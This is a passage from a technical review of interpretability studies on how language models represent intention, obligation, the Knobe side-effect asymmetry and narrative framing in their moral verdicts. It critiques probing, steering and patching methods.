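The high score for obligation needs a separate check because, in all 11 story templates, a person's role determines whether they have a duty to prevent the harm. A parent, for example, has a duty to supervise a child. Foreknowledge, by contrast, varies independently of role in all 11 templates, and intention does so in eight. A probe for obligation could therefore succeed by detecting who is in charge. Testing on a new setting stops the probe from memorising the word "general", but a model's hidden states for "general", "supervisor" and "parent" may well share a feature that reflects rank more than duty.

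People also infer duties from roles. Malle and colleagues point out that "he forgot his wife's birthday" already implies a duty, because the listener knows what husbands are expected to remember. A model can reasonably make the same kind of inference, but this leaves open whether it can also work out duty from the situation. Role alone doesn't guarantee a high probe score, since voluntariness also follows from role in every template and the probes for it were less consistent.

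Stories in which the higher-ranking person does not have the duty would test whether a probe detects duty or rank. For example, a general on leave might walk past a building site where a private is the safety officer on shift. If a probe trained on the existing stories assigned the obligation to the general, it would be detecting rank.

The models' answers also suggest that they make limited use of who had the duty. In stories without supervision or command, Qwen3-8B's ordering of people by responsibility correlated at 0.56 with the experts' ordering. The correlation fell to 0.16 in chains of command and to 0.06 in stories where one person supervises another, such as a parent and child. For blame it fell less, from 0.54 to 0.31 in the supervision stories. These correlations are rough, because the supervision stories have only two people each and the experts agreed less often about them. Still,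 the model does worst where obligation ought to matter most, even though a probe for obligation scores close to 90% in this model.

### Pushing the verdict

People who act deliberately often know what will follow, so a probe for intention may partly detect foreknowledge. Before steering, Yu and colleagues therefore subtract from each probe's weights whatever the other probes' weights can account for. Suppose the intention probe has the weights (3, 4) and the only other probe, for foreknowledge, has (1, 0). The shared part is (3, 0). Subtracting it leaves (0, 4), which becomes (0, 1) when scaled to length 1. With several other probes, whose weights form the columns of a matrix W, the calculation is

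v = w − W(WᵀW + γI)⁻¹Wᵀw,

where w holds the weights of the probe in question and γ is a positive constant that keeps the calculation stable. The researchers then scale v to length 1.

At the point where the model chooses its answer, the researchers add 8v to the hidden state to strengthen the dimension, or subtract 8v to weaken it. In the example, strengthening intention changes the state from (2, 1) to (2, 9). The foreknowledge probe multiplies only the first number, so its score stays the same. The model then produces one token, and the researchers take the highest-scoring of the four answers. Since every story ends badly, attribution theory generally predicts that strengthening any dimension will increase responsibility and blame.

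A question counts as a success only if every edit moves the model's answer the expected way. If the unedited answer about the soldier's blame is "low", for example, strengthening intention must raise it to "medium" or "high", and weakening intention must lower it to "no". Questions with an unedited answer of "no" or "high" need only one edit, because the answer can move only one way. The answer must also be higher after strengthening, and lower after weakening, than it is after either of two control edits of the same size. One control uses a random direction, and the other uses a direction from a probe trained on shuffled labels.

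A dimension passes at a given layer if significantly more than half of the questions succeed in each of the three comparisons (p < 0.01). With 100 questions, that means at least 63 successes in each comparison. Ties count as failures, whereas an ordinary sign test discards them, so a direction that moved 45 answers the right way and none the wrong way would fail. Counting questions avoids the problem with average shifts that Braun and colleagues found. The p-values are calculated as if all questions were independent, even though several can concern the same story.

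Intention and obligation passed in all five models, for both responsibility and blame, at 60% and 80% of the way through the layers. Of the 50 combinations of model, dimension and question type at each depth, 33 passed at 60% depth, compared with six at 20% and nine at the final layer. Intention and obligation account for 20 of the 33, and the other three dimensions passed in 13 of their 30 combinations. Voluntariness passed somewhere in the middle layers of every model, while controllability passed only at isolated layers.

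Foreknowledge passed the test on both blame and responsibility questions in the Llama models, but only on responsibility questions in the Qwen models. The Qwen result is odd, because ignorance is an excuse, and excuses should affect blame more than responsibility. It may mean little, since the test is demanding and foreknowledge could fail it on blame yet still have some effect.

For obligation, the results on blame are more informative than those on responsibility. "Responsible" can mean "in charge", as Malle and colleagues' complaint about the word suggests, so a direction for rank might raise a model's answer about responsibility without any moral judgment. It is harder to explain that direction's effect on blame this way.

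### A direction for intention or for blame?

All five predictions are of a harsher verdict, so a direction that only made the answer harsher would satisfy any of them. A probe could easily learn such a direction by accident, because people who act deliberately or neglect a duty tend to receive harsher verdicts, and the probes were trained on the hidden state that produces the verdict. The random and shuffled directions can't rule this out, because neither has any systematic link to the verdict. Subtracting the other probes' weights may remove part of a shared "more blame" component, but it would be safer to also train a probe on the verdict itself and subtract its weights.

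Steering along intention and obligation passed the strict test in the two smallest models, but their ordinary verdicts show almost no sign of depending on who intended what or who had a duty. Llama-3.2-1B chose the experts' label for about 14% of the questions about responsibility and 16% of those about blame, and DeepSeek-R1-1.5B did so for 29% and 25%. Random guessing would get 25%. Both models ranked the people in a story in an order nearly unrelated to the experts'. A pass therefore can't show that a model normally uses these dimensions to reach its verdict.

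Blame can also rise for reasons unrelated to the person being judged. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) steered models toward anger and asked them to rate blame and punishment in legal cases. When the models reasoned before answering, anger tended to raise both ratings, as it does in people. Without reasoning, the effect weakened, disappeared or reversed in some models. The steering added no information about what the defendant did, knew or owed to anyone. Malle and colleagues also separate anger from blame, partly because people can be angry about things that are no one's fault, such as the weather.

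The timing of the main intervention also limits the evidence, because the edit comes after the model has finished its written reasoning, when the verdict may already be settled. In another test, Yu and colleagues edited the last token of the prompt, so the effect had to last through the written reasoning to the answer. Some directions still passed at middle layers, mostly in the Llama models, but the results were uneven. The passes are better evidence that the dimensions can influence reasoning, because the edit comes well before the model chooses an answer word. The failures are ambiguous, since the effect of a single edit may fade as the model writes.

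The forked process that Malle and colleagues describe suggests a sharper test. If models follow it, strengthening obligation should increase blame much more for Mara with the sugar bowl than for Mara the poisoner. A direction that only made answers harsher would increase both, provided that blame was rated on a scale and neither rating started at the top. Yu and colleagues didn't test whether the effect of one dimension depends on another in this way.

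The five dimensions leave out causation, which offers another check. If Mara deliberately stirs something harmless into Tom's tea and lightning then kills him, strengthening a model's representation of intention should not make it blame her for his death.

### Deliberate acts and malicious motives

"Intention" in this benchmark means that the act was deliberate, and says nothing about whether the person wanted the harm. Mara means to stir the tea whether she takes the powder for sugar or knows that it is poison, so both versions of her get the same label. Some theories, including Shaver's, use the word for an intended outcome instead. Yu and colleagues chose the narrower meaning so that they could vary deliberate action and foreknowledge separately. Together, the two labels can identify someone who knowingly causes harm, but they can't distinguish a platoon leader who doesn't care about the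 workers from one who wants them hurt. (People's own ratings of intention also tend to rise when a side effect is harmful.)

*Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) comes closer to what separates those two platoon leaders. It trains a probe for motive on texts, written with a language model's help, in which every event appears with four different motives against an identical background. In one open model with 12 billion parameters, it finds that the probe responds to implied as well as stated motives and doesn't depend on a particular word or framing. The paper doesn't claim that the probe captures everything the model represents about motive.

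The main finding is that a model can match people's verdicts while attributing different motives than they do to the person being judged. Four leading models from another family showed the same pattern of behaviour, although the study didn't examine their internal representations. Agreement with people is therefore weaker evidence of how a model reaches its verdict. A model could rate Mara's poisoning of Tom 9 out of 10 for wrongness, as many people would, and still underestimate how much she wanted him dead.

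## Does harm change what models count as intentional?

Attribution theory treats intention as an input to blame, but people are also more likely to call an act intentional when its outcome is bad. If models do the same, their representation of "intentional" may already include a judgment of the outcome, and a verdict based on it would be less act-based than it looks.

### The chairman and the environment

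In *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, the philosopher Joshua Knobe (2003) gave 78 people in a Manhattan park a short story. A vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will increase profits and also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care about harming the environment and just wants profit. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment. Others read the same story with "help" in place of "harm". Of those who read about harm, 82% said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23% of those who read about help said he had helped it intentionally.

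In a second story, a lieutenant who cares only about capturing a hill sends soldiers either into the enemy's line of fire or out of it. The gap was similar, at 77% to 30%. Across both stories, people gave an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame but only 1.4 for praise, and those who gave more blame or praise were more likely to call the side effect intentional.

This asymmetry is now called the Knobe effect. *Quantifying the Knobe effect* (Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder, 2026) repeated the chairman experiment with a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany and found a larger gap, of 90.5% to 7.5%. The effect may not be universal, since a Persian-language study, *سنجش تکرار پذیری اثر نوب*, did not find it with an Iranian sample and more varied stories.

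Both chairmen know what will happen, pursue the same goal and express the same indifference. Ngo, Kelly and colleagues (2015) explain in *Two Distinct Moral Mechanisms for Ascribing and Denying Intentionality* that law and moral philosophy have traditionally treated intention only as an input to moral judgment. For example, intention can turn manslaughter into murder. If harm also makes an act seem more intentional, it affects the verdict both as an outcome and through the perceived intention. The stories of Yu and colleagues all end badly, so their intention probe couldn't show whether harm has this effect.

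Three early chatbots showed the effect in an extreme form. Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, collected about 100 answers from each of four models, split between the two versions of the chairman story. GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Claude 2.1 always called the harm intentional and never the help, while Llama 2 showed a smaller gap. Text matching could explain this, because philosophers and psychologists have discussed the story so often that the training data probably included it, along with the usual answers.

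The order of the answer options can also matter. In *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, GPT-3.5 gave the helpful chairman the highest degree of praise over 99% of the time when that option was listed last, but only about 4% of the time when it was listed first. It gave the harmful chairman the highest degree of blame in at least 94% of answers with either order.

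### Before and after instruction tuning

*Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli, 2025) uses less familiar stories and examines the models' internals. Its 80 scenarios come from Ngo and colleagues, and half have a harmful side effect while the other half have a helpful one. In one, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline. He knows it will kill babies and doesn't care. The model rates from 0 to 10 whether he intentionally caused their deaths.

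The researchers put these scenarios to base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma. They sampled 283 answers to each scenario, to match the number of people in an earlier experiment, and varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is. They then calculated

gap = mean rating for harmful side effects − mean rating for helpful ones.

The table gives the two mean ratings, harmful first, and the gap between them. The human figures come from a separate study in which 22 people rated 20 of the 80 scenarios.

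| | Base: harmful, helpful | Base gap | Tuned: harmful, helpful | Tuned gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 3.63, 3.68 | −0.05 | 6.97, 5.27 | 1.70 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.59, 5.35 | 0.24 | 8.15, 6.55 | 1.60 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.61, 3.55 | 0.06 | 8.06, 6.39 | 1.67 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.56, 3.65 | −0.09 | 7.76, 4.68 | 3.08 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 4.76, 4.25 | 0.51 | 9.92, 6.09 | 3.83 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 4.83, 4.44 | 0.39 | 9.83, 3.76 | 6.07 |
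| People | | | 7.62, 4.47 | 3.15 |

Every tuned model has a clear gap, and no base model has a gap above 0.51. Only the two larger Gemma models exceed the human gap, although Raimondi and colleagues suggest that models often amplify human biases. Llama and Mistral show about half the human gap. The gap grows with model size in Gemma but not in Llama. The statistical tests use the 283 rounds of answers as the sample, so they show that the gaps aren't due to chance in the sampling. They give less evidence about whether the gaps would be as large with 80 different stories.

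It is also unclear whether the base models lack the bias or are just bad at rating. Their averages all fall between 3.5 and 5.6, as might happen if a model picked numbers with little regard to the story. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* reports the same problem with a newer model, Gemma 4 12B. On a six-point scale, the tuned version's ratings differed by 2.32 to 2.71 points between texts that stated a motive and texts that stated its opposite. The base version's ratings differed by only 0.45 to 0.50, so the researchers considered their planned comparison of the two versions uninformative.

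Testing the older models on easier stories could settle whether tuning introduced the asymmetry. If a base model rated a planned murder several points above an accident but still rated the two chairmen alike, tuning would have introduced it. If the model couldn't distinguish the murder from the accident, tuning may have taught it to use the scale, which then exposed an asymmetry it had already learned from human text. Raimondi and colleagues think that tuning amplifies something latent in the base model.

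### Putting the base model's state into the tuned model

To find where the effect arises, the researchers used a variant of activation patching in which the prompt stays the same and the hidden state moves from the base model to the tuned one. This is possible because both have the same architecture and split text into the same tokens. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Choose a layer l and set two totals to zero, one for harmful scenarios and one for helpful ones.
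2. Run a scenario through the base model and store its hidden state after each layer.
3. Insert the stored state from layer l into the tuned model, and let the tuned model's remaining layers process it and produce a rating.
4. Add the rating to the total for that type of scenario.
5. After all 80 scenarios, divide each total by 40 and subtract the helpful average from the harmful one. This is the gap that remains after patching layer l.
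6. Repeat for every other layer.

Patching the best layer reduced the gap from 1.60 to 0.00 in Llama-3.1-8B, from 1.67 to 0.00 in Mistral-7B and from 3.83 to 0.03 in Gemma-2-9B. Raimondi and colleagues conclude that tuning encodes the bias in a small set of middle-to-late layers, and that patching can remove it without retraining.

### Does the patch locate the bias?

The results don't show that the bias is in one layer. The hidden state is a running total of the layers' outputs, so replacing it at layer 11 discards everything that tuning changed in layers 1 to 11. The patched model therefore combines the base model's layers up to layer 11 with the tuned model's later layers.

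Suppose a model has ten layers and tuning makes each one add 0.16 to the gap, for a total of 1.6. Patching at layer 5 would leave a gap of 0.8, and patching at layer 10 would leave none, even though the bias is spread evenly. To locate the bias, researchers would need to replace only what a single layer adds, or find a sudden drop in the gap from one layer to the next. Patching the tuned model's state into the base model would also help, by showing whether it creates a gap there.

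The gaps of 0.00 and 0.03 are also the lowest that any layer produced, and the researchers picked those layers after seeing the results. Both are smaller than the base models' own gaps of 0.24 in Llama and 0.51 in Gemma, which the patched models should roughly match if the patch only restored the base model's judgments. The gaps may be smaller because the researchers picked the minimum of dozens of noisy results, or because the patched model is a hybrid that responds less to the story. Choosing the layer with half of the scenarios and measuring the gap on the other half would remove the selection problem. Reporting the two average ratings would help test whether the hybrid responds less, because a model that answers 5 to everything also has a gap of zero.

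General tests of ability show that the patch affects much more than judgments of intention. For these, the researchers patched Llama at layer 11, Mistral at layer 15 and Gemma at layer 19. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects, the patch undid about 80% of the change that tuning had made in Llama, 96% in Mistral and 79% in Gemma. (In Mistral, this raised the score, because tuning had lowered it.)

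Raimondi and colleagues describe the loss in performance as minor because average scores on four tests fell by about 1 percentage point or less. In Mistral, however, that average includes a fall of almost 10 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Llama kept most of its gain from tuning on that test, so the patch doesn't undo tuning completely. But it undoes so much of the tuning that the loss of the Knobe effect is weak evidence for a separate moral component.

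The experiment shows that the effect depends on changes that tuning made before the patched layer. In Llama, that is layer 11, only about a third of the way through the model. The patched model keeps all the later tuned layers, yet the researchers chose layer 11 partly because patching it left a small gap. The later layers therefore can't produce the full effect from the base model's state alone, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the bias is in the middle-to-late layers.

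### Valence or intention?

That claim also rests on a comparison of hidden states. At each layer, Raimondi and colleagues averaged the last token's hidden state over the harmful scenarios, did the same for the helpful ones, and took the absolute difference:

δ = |mean(harmful) − mean(helpful)|.

The differences were small throughout the base models but large in the middle-to-late layers of the tuned ones. However, the side effect is good in one group of scenarios and bad in the other, and a model that represented that distinction would show such a difference even if it represented both chairmen's side effects as equally intentional. Because the last token comes just before the rating, a difference in the late layers might also reflect the rating the model is about to output.

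Adding one chairman who acts in order to harm the environment and another who acts in order to help it would separate valence from intention. A direction for intention should distinguish these two from the chairmen who don't care about the environment, while a direction for valence should distinguish those who harm it from those who help it, whatever they want.

Valence and motive can be hard to separate, even with vectors made for particular motives. The study of Gemma 4 12B asked the model why a doctor had reported a colleague's fraud. The researchers steered the model toward an intent to harm the colleague until its ratings of that motive matched people's. This also brought its ratings of self-interest, another unflattering motive, to within 0.06 points of the human level. They conclude that their vectors acted "by valence rather than by motive". But valence can't fully explain the result,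 because the same steering also raised the model's ratings of the doctor's concern for others. Part of the effect may be that the vector made the model give higher ratings in general.

### Bias or correct use of the word?

Raimondi and colleagues call the Knobe effect a bias, but philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether people who show it are making a mistake. *The Dual Process model* treats the answer "intentional" in the harmful case as illogical, because the person did not intend the side effect. One explanation for such an error is that people react emotionally to the harm, want to blame someone, and so exaggerate the intention.

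Ngo and colleagues found some evidence that emotion plays a role. In their brain-scan experiment, stronger negative emotion predicted higher ratings of intention for harmful side effects but not for helpful ones. People rated helpful side effects as less intentional when they thought the conduct was rarer. The data fitted a model in which emotion affects blame, which then affects judgments of intention, better than one in which judgments of intention come before blame, although both had some support. *Cold Side-Effect Effect* argues instead that moral considerations affect judgments of intention without emotion.

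According to Schmidt-Petri and colleagues, Knobe thinks the ordinary concept of intention is itself normative. If he is right, someone who takes the harm into account may be using the word "intentionally" correctly.

Others question whether the two chairmen have the same state of mind. *Moral judgment as information processing* points out that people expect others to prevent harm and promote good. Indifference to a harm therefore suggests the chairman is fairly willing to see it happen, while indifference to a benefit doesn't suggest he welcomes it. When researchers made the harmful chairman less welcoming of the harm and the helpful one more welcoming of the benefit, people judged the two side effects equally intentional.

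The answer options people are given may also create part of the effect. In *Can Unintended Side Effects be Intentional?*, people who could choose among several descriptions rarely called a harmful side effect intentional. They distinguished causing it knowingly from causing it intentionally, even when the act was immoral.

What a model's gap means depends on which explanation is right. If the gap comes from the chairman's attitude, it is compatible with act-based evaluation, because the model is inferring something about the agent. Bill's indifference to killing babies, for example, reveals much more about him than indifference to helping them would. If the gap comes directly from the badness of the outcome, the model's judgment of intention is partly outcome-based. *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment* (2024) suggests that we may want models to be more objective than people in this respect,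 in which case removing the gap would improve the model. But if the gap reflects a sound inference about attitude, removing it would make the model worse at understanding people.

Researchers could test whether tuned models respond to the chairman's attitude or to the outcome by giving them stories about a chairman who regrets the harm and one who is glad of the benefit. The models should also be offered "knowingly but not intentionally" as an answer. If the gap between the harm and benefit verdicts disappeared once the attitudes matched, the model would probably be responding to attitude. If the gap remained, outcome would be the better explanation. Raimondi and colleagues asked only about "intentionally", and nobody appears to have run this test on models or repeated the patching experiment.

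## Can a model represent how an act is described without using it in the verdict?

The chairman experiments change the outcome of an act. A story's wording can also change while its facts stay the same. "Poor Mara could not bring herself to hand over the antidote" and "heartless Mara held on to the antidote" describe the same omission, so a verdict that depends only on what Mara did should be the same for both. A model could represent the difference in tone and still give the same verdict, if it doesn't use the tone to reach that verdict.

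*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) shows that small models processing strings of nested brackets can represent properties without using them. To continue such a string, a model must identify the last open bracket, because that one must close first. Probes decoded this bracket from the hidden states, along with two other properties of the nesting, depth and distance. Removing the directions for depth and distance had almost no effect on performance, but blocking the model's attention to the last open bracket made performance collapse.

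### One event, three tellings

In *Decoded but Unused* (2026), Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz looked for a similar gap in moral verdicts. They took 50 dilemmas from the manga series *Attack on Titan* and 50 from *Game of Thrones*, and wrote a sympathetic, a condemning and an abstract version of each, mostly a paragraph long. They then asked the model whether the actions were justified. They measured its verdict as the logit difference between "Yes" and "No", and the shift in verdict as the sympathetic version's difference minus the condemning version's.

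The main comparison is between the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-3-4B, a small model from Google. They share the same architecture, vocabulary and original training, so any difference between them should come from the later tuning.

| | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Best probe accuracy, sympathetic or condemning | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Average shift in logit difference | 0.04 | 12.18 |
| 95% interval for the shift | −0.09 to 0.16 | 9.48 to 14.82 |
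| Dilemmas that shift toward "Yes" | 51% | 83% |

In the tuned model, the average logit difference was about −12 for condemning versions, −8 for abstract ones and +0.10 for sympathetic ones. On average, sympathetic versions moved the model from a firm "No" to a near tie. The median shift was 6.83, so a minority of dilemmas with very large shifts raised the average.

Konrad and colleagues conclude that the model already represented the framing before tuning, and that tuning changes how the model reads it out. Scale could explain part of the contrast, since tuned models tend to produce more extreme logits. But the intervals imply that the standard deviation of the shifts across dilemmas was about 0.6 in the base model and 14 in the tuned one. The average shift is therefore 0.06 standard deviations in the base model and 0.9 in the tuned one, so the base model shows almost no shift even on its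 own scale.

Konrad and colleagues' probes reached an accuracy of at least 0.85 on held-out dilemmas at every layer, including the earliest, which suggests that vocabulary and narrative perspective account for much of their success. The paper reports no classifier trained on the text alone. *Shingeki no Features*, the group's earlier report on 40 of these dilemmas, gives a peak accuracy of 80% after controls for writing style. Framing consists partly of wording, so a probe that detects wording does detect part of the framing, but its success doesn't show that the model represents sympathy or condemnation as such.

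### The angle between framing and verdict

To see where the framing might enter the verdict, Konrad and colleagues compared two directions at each layer. The framing direction is the difference of means between sympathetic and condemning versions, taken at the last token. The judgment direction is the weights the model uses to score "Yes" minus those it uses to score "No". The cosine of the angle between them is

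cos = (framing · judgment) / (length of framing × length of judgment).

Suppose each hidden state has two numbers and the judgment direction is (1, 0), so only the first number affects the answer. If the framing direction is (0, 4), the cosine between the two directions is 0. A probe could separate the two tellings easily, but the logit difference would be the same for both. If the framing direction is (3, 4), the cosine is 3/5 = 0.6 and a sympathetic telling raises the logit difference by 3.

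In the base model, the cosine never exceeded 0.052 in size. In the tuned model, it stayed below 0.05 through layer 22, then rose to 0.31 at layer 25 of 34, an angle of about 72 degrees. Two random directions in this model's 2,560 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in size, so the rise to 0.31 is well clear of noise. The paper's headline figure, an 8.4-fold ratio between the tuned and base models' cosines at layer 25, means little because the base model's value of 0.04 is close to noise.

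A low cosine doesn't show that the model ignores the framing. The toy calculation is exact only for the final hidden state. At earlier layers, a difference perpendicular to the judgment direction can still change the answer, because later layers can transform it. In the tuned model, for example, the cosine is still below 0.05 at layer 20, yet patching the hidden state there shifts the verdict substantially. The base model's flat cosine is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't use the framing, and the main evidence is the shift of 0.04.

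### Tracing the effect in the tuned model

In the patching experiment, Konrad and colleagues copied the last token's hidden state at layer 20 from one version of a dilemma into the other and measured the fraction of the difference between the two verdicts that this recovered. They used the 83 dilemmas where the verdicts differed by at least 2 logits, because the fraction is unstable when the difference is small. Copying from the condemning version into the sympathetic one recovered 0.885 of the difference, but copying the other way recovered 0.521. On the 65 dilemmas with a difference of at least 4 logits, the figures were 0.787 and 0.234.

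Applying those first two fractions to the overall averages gives a shift from about 0 to −11 when a sympathetic story receives the condemning state, but only from −12 to about −6, still a clear "No", when a condemning story receives the sympathetic state. Konrad and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the model's tendency to condemn, since even the abstract versions average −8. It may also arise partly because the patch replaces only one token's state at one layer. The 14 layers above it can still use the original story, and a condemning story may contain enough to undo part of the change.

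The patch copies all the information in the last token's state at layer 20, including any differences in facts as well as tone. It shows that the information is present by that layer, but not that the framing direction carries it. Copying a condemning state from an unrelated dilemma would have helped to show whether the patch transfers a judgment of this particular act or a general tendency to answer "No".

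The group then ranked attention heads by how strongly their output differed along the judgment direction between the two tellings. Replacing each of the top ten heads' output with its average over the dataset cut the shift by 59%, from 12.18 to 5.04. Doing the same to ten random heads from the same layers gave an average shift of 12.41. Another ten heads work against the effect, and replacing their outputs with averages raised the shift to 14.65. The strongest heads are in layers 23 and 24, just before the cosine peaks.

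Just 10 of the 272 heads account for much of the effect. However, the ranking selects heads that push the answer toward "Yes" or "No", and such heads might matter for many yes-or-no questions. The researchers also chose and tested the heads on the same 100 dilemmas. The result identifies a late step through which framing affects the answer, but doesn't show what the earlier layers computed about the act.

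To test how many dimensions the framing takes up, the researchers also subtracted the condemning hidden state from the sympathetic one for each dilemma and found the four directions that best captured how these differences varied. Removing the four directions at layer 20 shrank the shift by 76%. When the researchers first made them perpendicular to the judgment direction, removing them still shrank the shift by 82%, compared with at most 23% for 20 random sets of four directions. Removing only the judgment direction shrank it by 20%. So at layer 20, most of the information that will move the verdict is not yet encoded as a leaning toward "Yes" or "No".

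This result seems to conflict with the earlier report, where steering along the average framing direction recovered less than 5% of the gap between verdicts. The two results are compatible if the framing takes different forms in different dilemmas. Suppose the differences for two dilemmas are (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their average is (1, 0), so steering along it doesn't change the second number, where most of the difference lies. A four-dimensional subspace can include both numbers. *Shingeki no Features* concludes that the causal mechanism is spread out and can't be reduced to one direction, which weakens the simple view that the feature a probe finds is the one that drives the verdict.

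The average shift was positive in all ten tuned models, including Gemma-3-4B, and ranged from 3.60 in Llama-3.1-8B to 17.75 in Qwen-2.5-32B. The peak cosine was above 0.20 in every model, but its size didn't predict the size of the shift. Llama had the smallest shift, yet its peak cosine of 0.25 was not far below Gemma-3-4B's. The behaviour replicates well in tuned models, but the patching and ablation results come from Gemma-3-4B alone.

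All of these shifts also depend on one wording of the question, in which approval always means "Yes". *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) varied the question, the order of the options and the answer labels across 20 dilemmas to separate a model's verdict from its pull toward a particular word. In Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, switching between "approve" and "oppose" produced an apparent bias of −0.91 on a scale from −1 to 1, of which −0.70 came from the answer word and −0.21 from its position. A constant pull toward "No" would cancel out of the shift that Konrad and colleagues measured, but a pull toward "Yes" that grew with the warmth of the text would remain in it. Asking "Are these actions wrong?" would expose such a pull, because sympathy should then favour "No".

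### Did the base model treat the prompt as a question?

Only one base model supports the claim that models don't use framing before tuning. As with the base models that rated intention, the prompt format may explain its flat result. If the model didn't process the prompt as a yes-or-no question, its scores for "Yes" and "No" might hardly depend on the story.

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) tested the same two versions of Gemma-3-4B on statements whose truth is known, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". Its sensitivity score is 0 when a model can't tell true statements from false ones and 4.54 when it makes essentially no errors. A probe on the base model scored 4.54, but the base model's own answers scored 0.06. After tuning, the answers scored 3.46. Konrad and colleagues describe the same pattern, but this task doesn't involve morality.

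It supports their account in one respect, because the information was plainly present and the answers didn't reflect it. It also suggests that the gap may have little to do with moral framing. The Gemma 3 base models in Laubrock's truth tests put only 18% to 32% of their probability on "True" and "False", so most of it went to other words. The question still had some effect on their answers, since the 4B base model scored 0.81 on statements about assorted facts. Konrad and colleagues don't report how much probability their base model put on "Yes" and "No", or whether it could answer an easy question in the same format.

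The researchers report that loading Gemma-3 in the usual way can silently give the model random output weights, which makes the cosine indistinguishable from noise at every layer. They used their own loading code to avoid this. The fault would produce a flat result much like the base model's, so a few easy questions would have been a useful check here too.

The format of a prompt can hide abilities that a base model has. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) measured how often models abandon a correct answer because the prompt hints at a wrong one. In chat format, tuning seemed to increase this rate in four of six models. In plain text, which base models can follow, the increase disappeared or reversed in three of those four. Without any training, placing eight ordinary dialogue turns before the question raised the rate in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B from 0.22 to 0.69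 on questions where a tuned model abandons the correct answer. The base model therefore already had most of what it needed to follow the hints.

The choice of model family may also matter. In *From Geometry to Behavior*, Xu (2026) steered seven pairs of base and tuned models toward explaining things by analogy. The direction existed in every base model, but steering along it did almost nothing in Gemma-2 base models. It had some effect in Qwen-2.5 base models, whose original training already includes instructions and answers. Likewise, the base versions of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 got Laubrock's negated statements right. Konrad and colleagues tested four tuned Qwen-2.5 models, and the matching base models might well have responded to framing.

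High probe accuracy in both versions also doesn't show that tuning left the representation unchanged. Laubrock inserted the base Gemma-3-4B model's hidden states for a negated statement into the tuned model at layer 11. The tuned model's score fell from 3.42 to 0.09, although its later layers and the rest of the prompt were unchanged. Tuning had therefore altered how the model represented the statement itself, even though a probe at the end of the prompt did well before and after tuning. The base model's low probability on the answer words matters less here, because the tuned model gives the answers. The same swap with sympathetic and condemning stories would test whether tuning changes only the readout.

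### Do the tellings describe the same act?

The published examples differ in the facts they include as well as in tone. If they differed only in how the story was told, a shift of 12 logits would be a serious fault in act-based evaluation, because the verdict would depend on something other than what the person did. In one dilemma from *Attack on Titan*, a man unleashes giants that will kill most of humanity. He narrates the sympathetic version and explains that every nation has agreed to exterminate his people. A refugee boy whom he kills narrates the condemning version, leaving out that threat and describing the deaths of his own family and village. Someone who judged only by outcomes would have reason to answer the two versions differently, and so would someone who cared about the man's reasons.

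The *Game of Thrones* example even changes whose conduct is in question. A servant named Hodor dies holding a door shut so that others can escape. The sympathetic version praises him for not hesitating, while the condemning version is about the people who used him and stresses that he couldn't have refused. "Are these actions justified?" therefore refers to Hodor's act in the first version and the other people's in the second, so a model that evaluated acts perfectly should change its answer.

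Konrad and colleagues still found an average shift of 10.78 in ten dilemmas with matched length, style and emotional vocabulary, and all ten moved toward "Yes". The shift therefore doesn't depend on loaded words, and differences in facts and perspective are a more likely cause. When they replaced the names in 40 dilemmas, the shift fell from 8.96 to 6.19, so familiarity with the fiction may explain some of the effect but not most of it.

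There is also some evidence that the act itself matters. In 17 dilemmas, the sympathetic version made the tuned model less likely to answer "Yes". In 15 of these, a wrongdoer, such as an abusive parent or a war criminal, tells the story in the first person. Excluding those 15 raises the average shift to 15.22, which implies that their own average is about −5. Konrad and colleagues take this to mean that the model responds to the depicted action and not to the narrator's stance. The model could also be responding to language that sounds like an excuse. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) found that adding a line such as "I don't think I did anything wrong here" to people's accounts of everyday conflicts made models slightly more likely to put the fault on the narrator alone.

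Emotional wording can also give information about the act. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that compassion in a description raises models' ratings of how acceptable the conduct is, while anger and disgust lower them. The paper suggests that a narrator's relief also lowers the ratings because it implies the narrator expected something bad to happen. A model that makes this inference is attributing foreknowledge to the narrator, which can legitimately affect blame.

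Van Nuenen and Sachdeva came closer to changing only how a story was told. They had a language model rewrite 2,939 conflicts from a Reddit forum, and two reviewers agreed that all 100 rewrites they checked preserved the central conflict. Minor edits, such as a change of weather, altered 7.5% of the verdicts of four large models, which is about how often verdicts changed when the same question was repeated. Retelling the conflict from another point of view, or in the first person without the forum's usual language, altered 24.3%. This is much better evidence of a fault than the fictional dilemmas provide, although the study didn't examine the models' internal representations. The verdicts were also sensitive to the prompt's layout, since moving the same instructions from the user's message to the system prompt changed 22.5% of verdicts on the unedited conflicts.

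## Is there a mechanism for moral judgment, or one for good and bad in general?

The attention heads that Konrad and colleagues traced might serve any yes-or-no question. Similarly, any component that changes a moral verdict might serve judgments of good and bad in general. If a model condemns Mara with the same components it uses to call a rainy holiday bad, finding those components doesn't show that the model evaluated what she did.

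Liga, Yu and Magnini tested this in 14 models in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (November 2026). A prompt such as "Mocking a crying child at the playground is morally" combines moral content, a judgment of conduct and the cue word "morally", so they varied each of the three separately.

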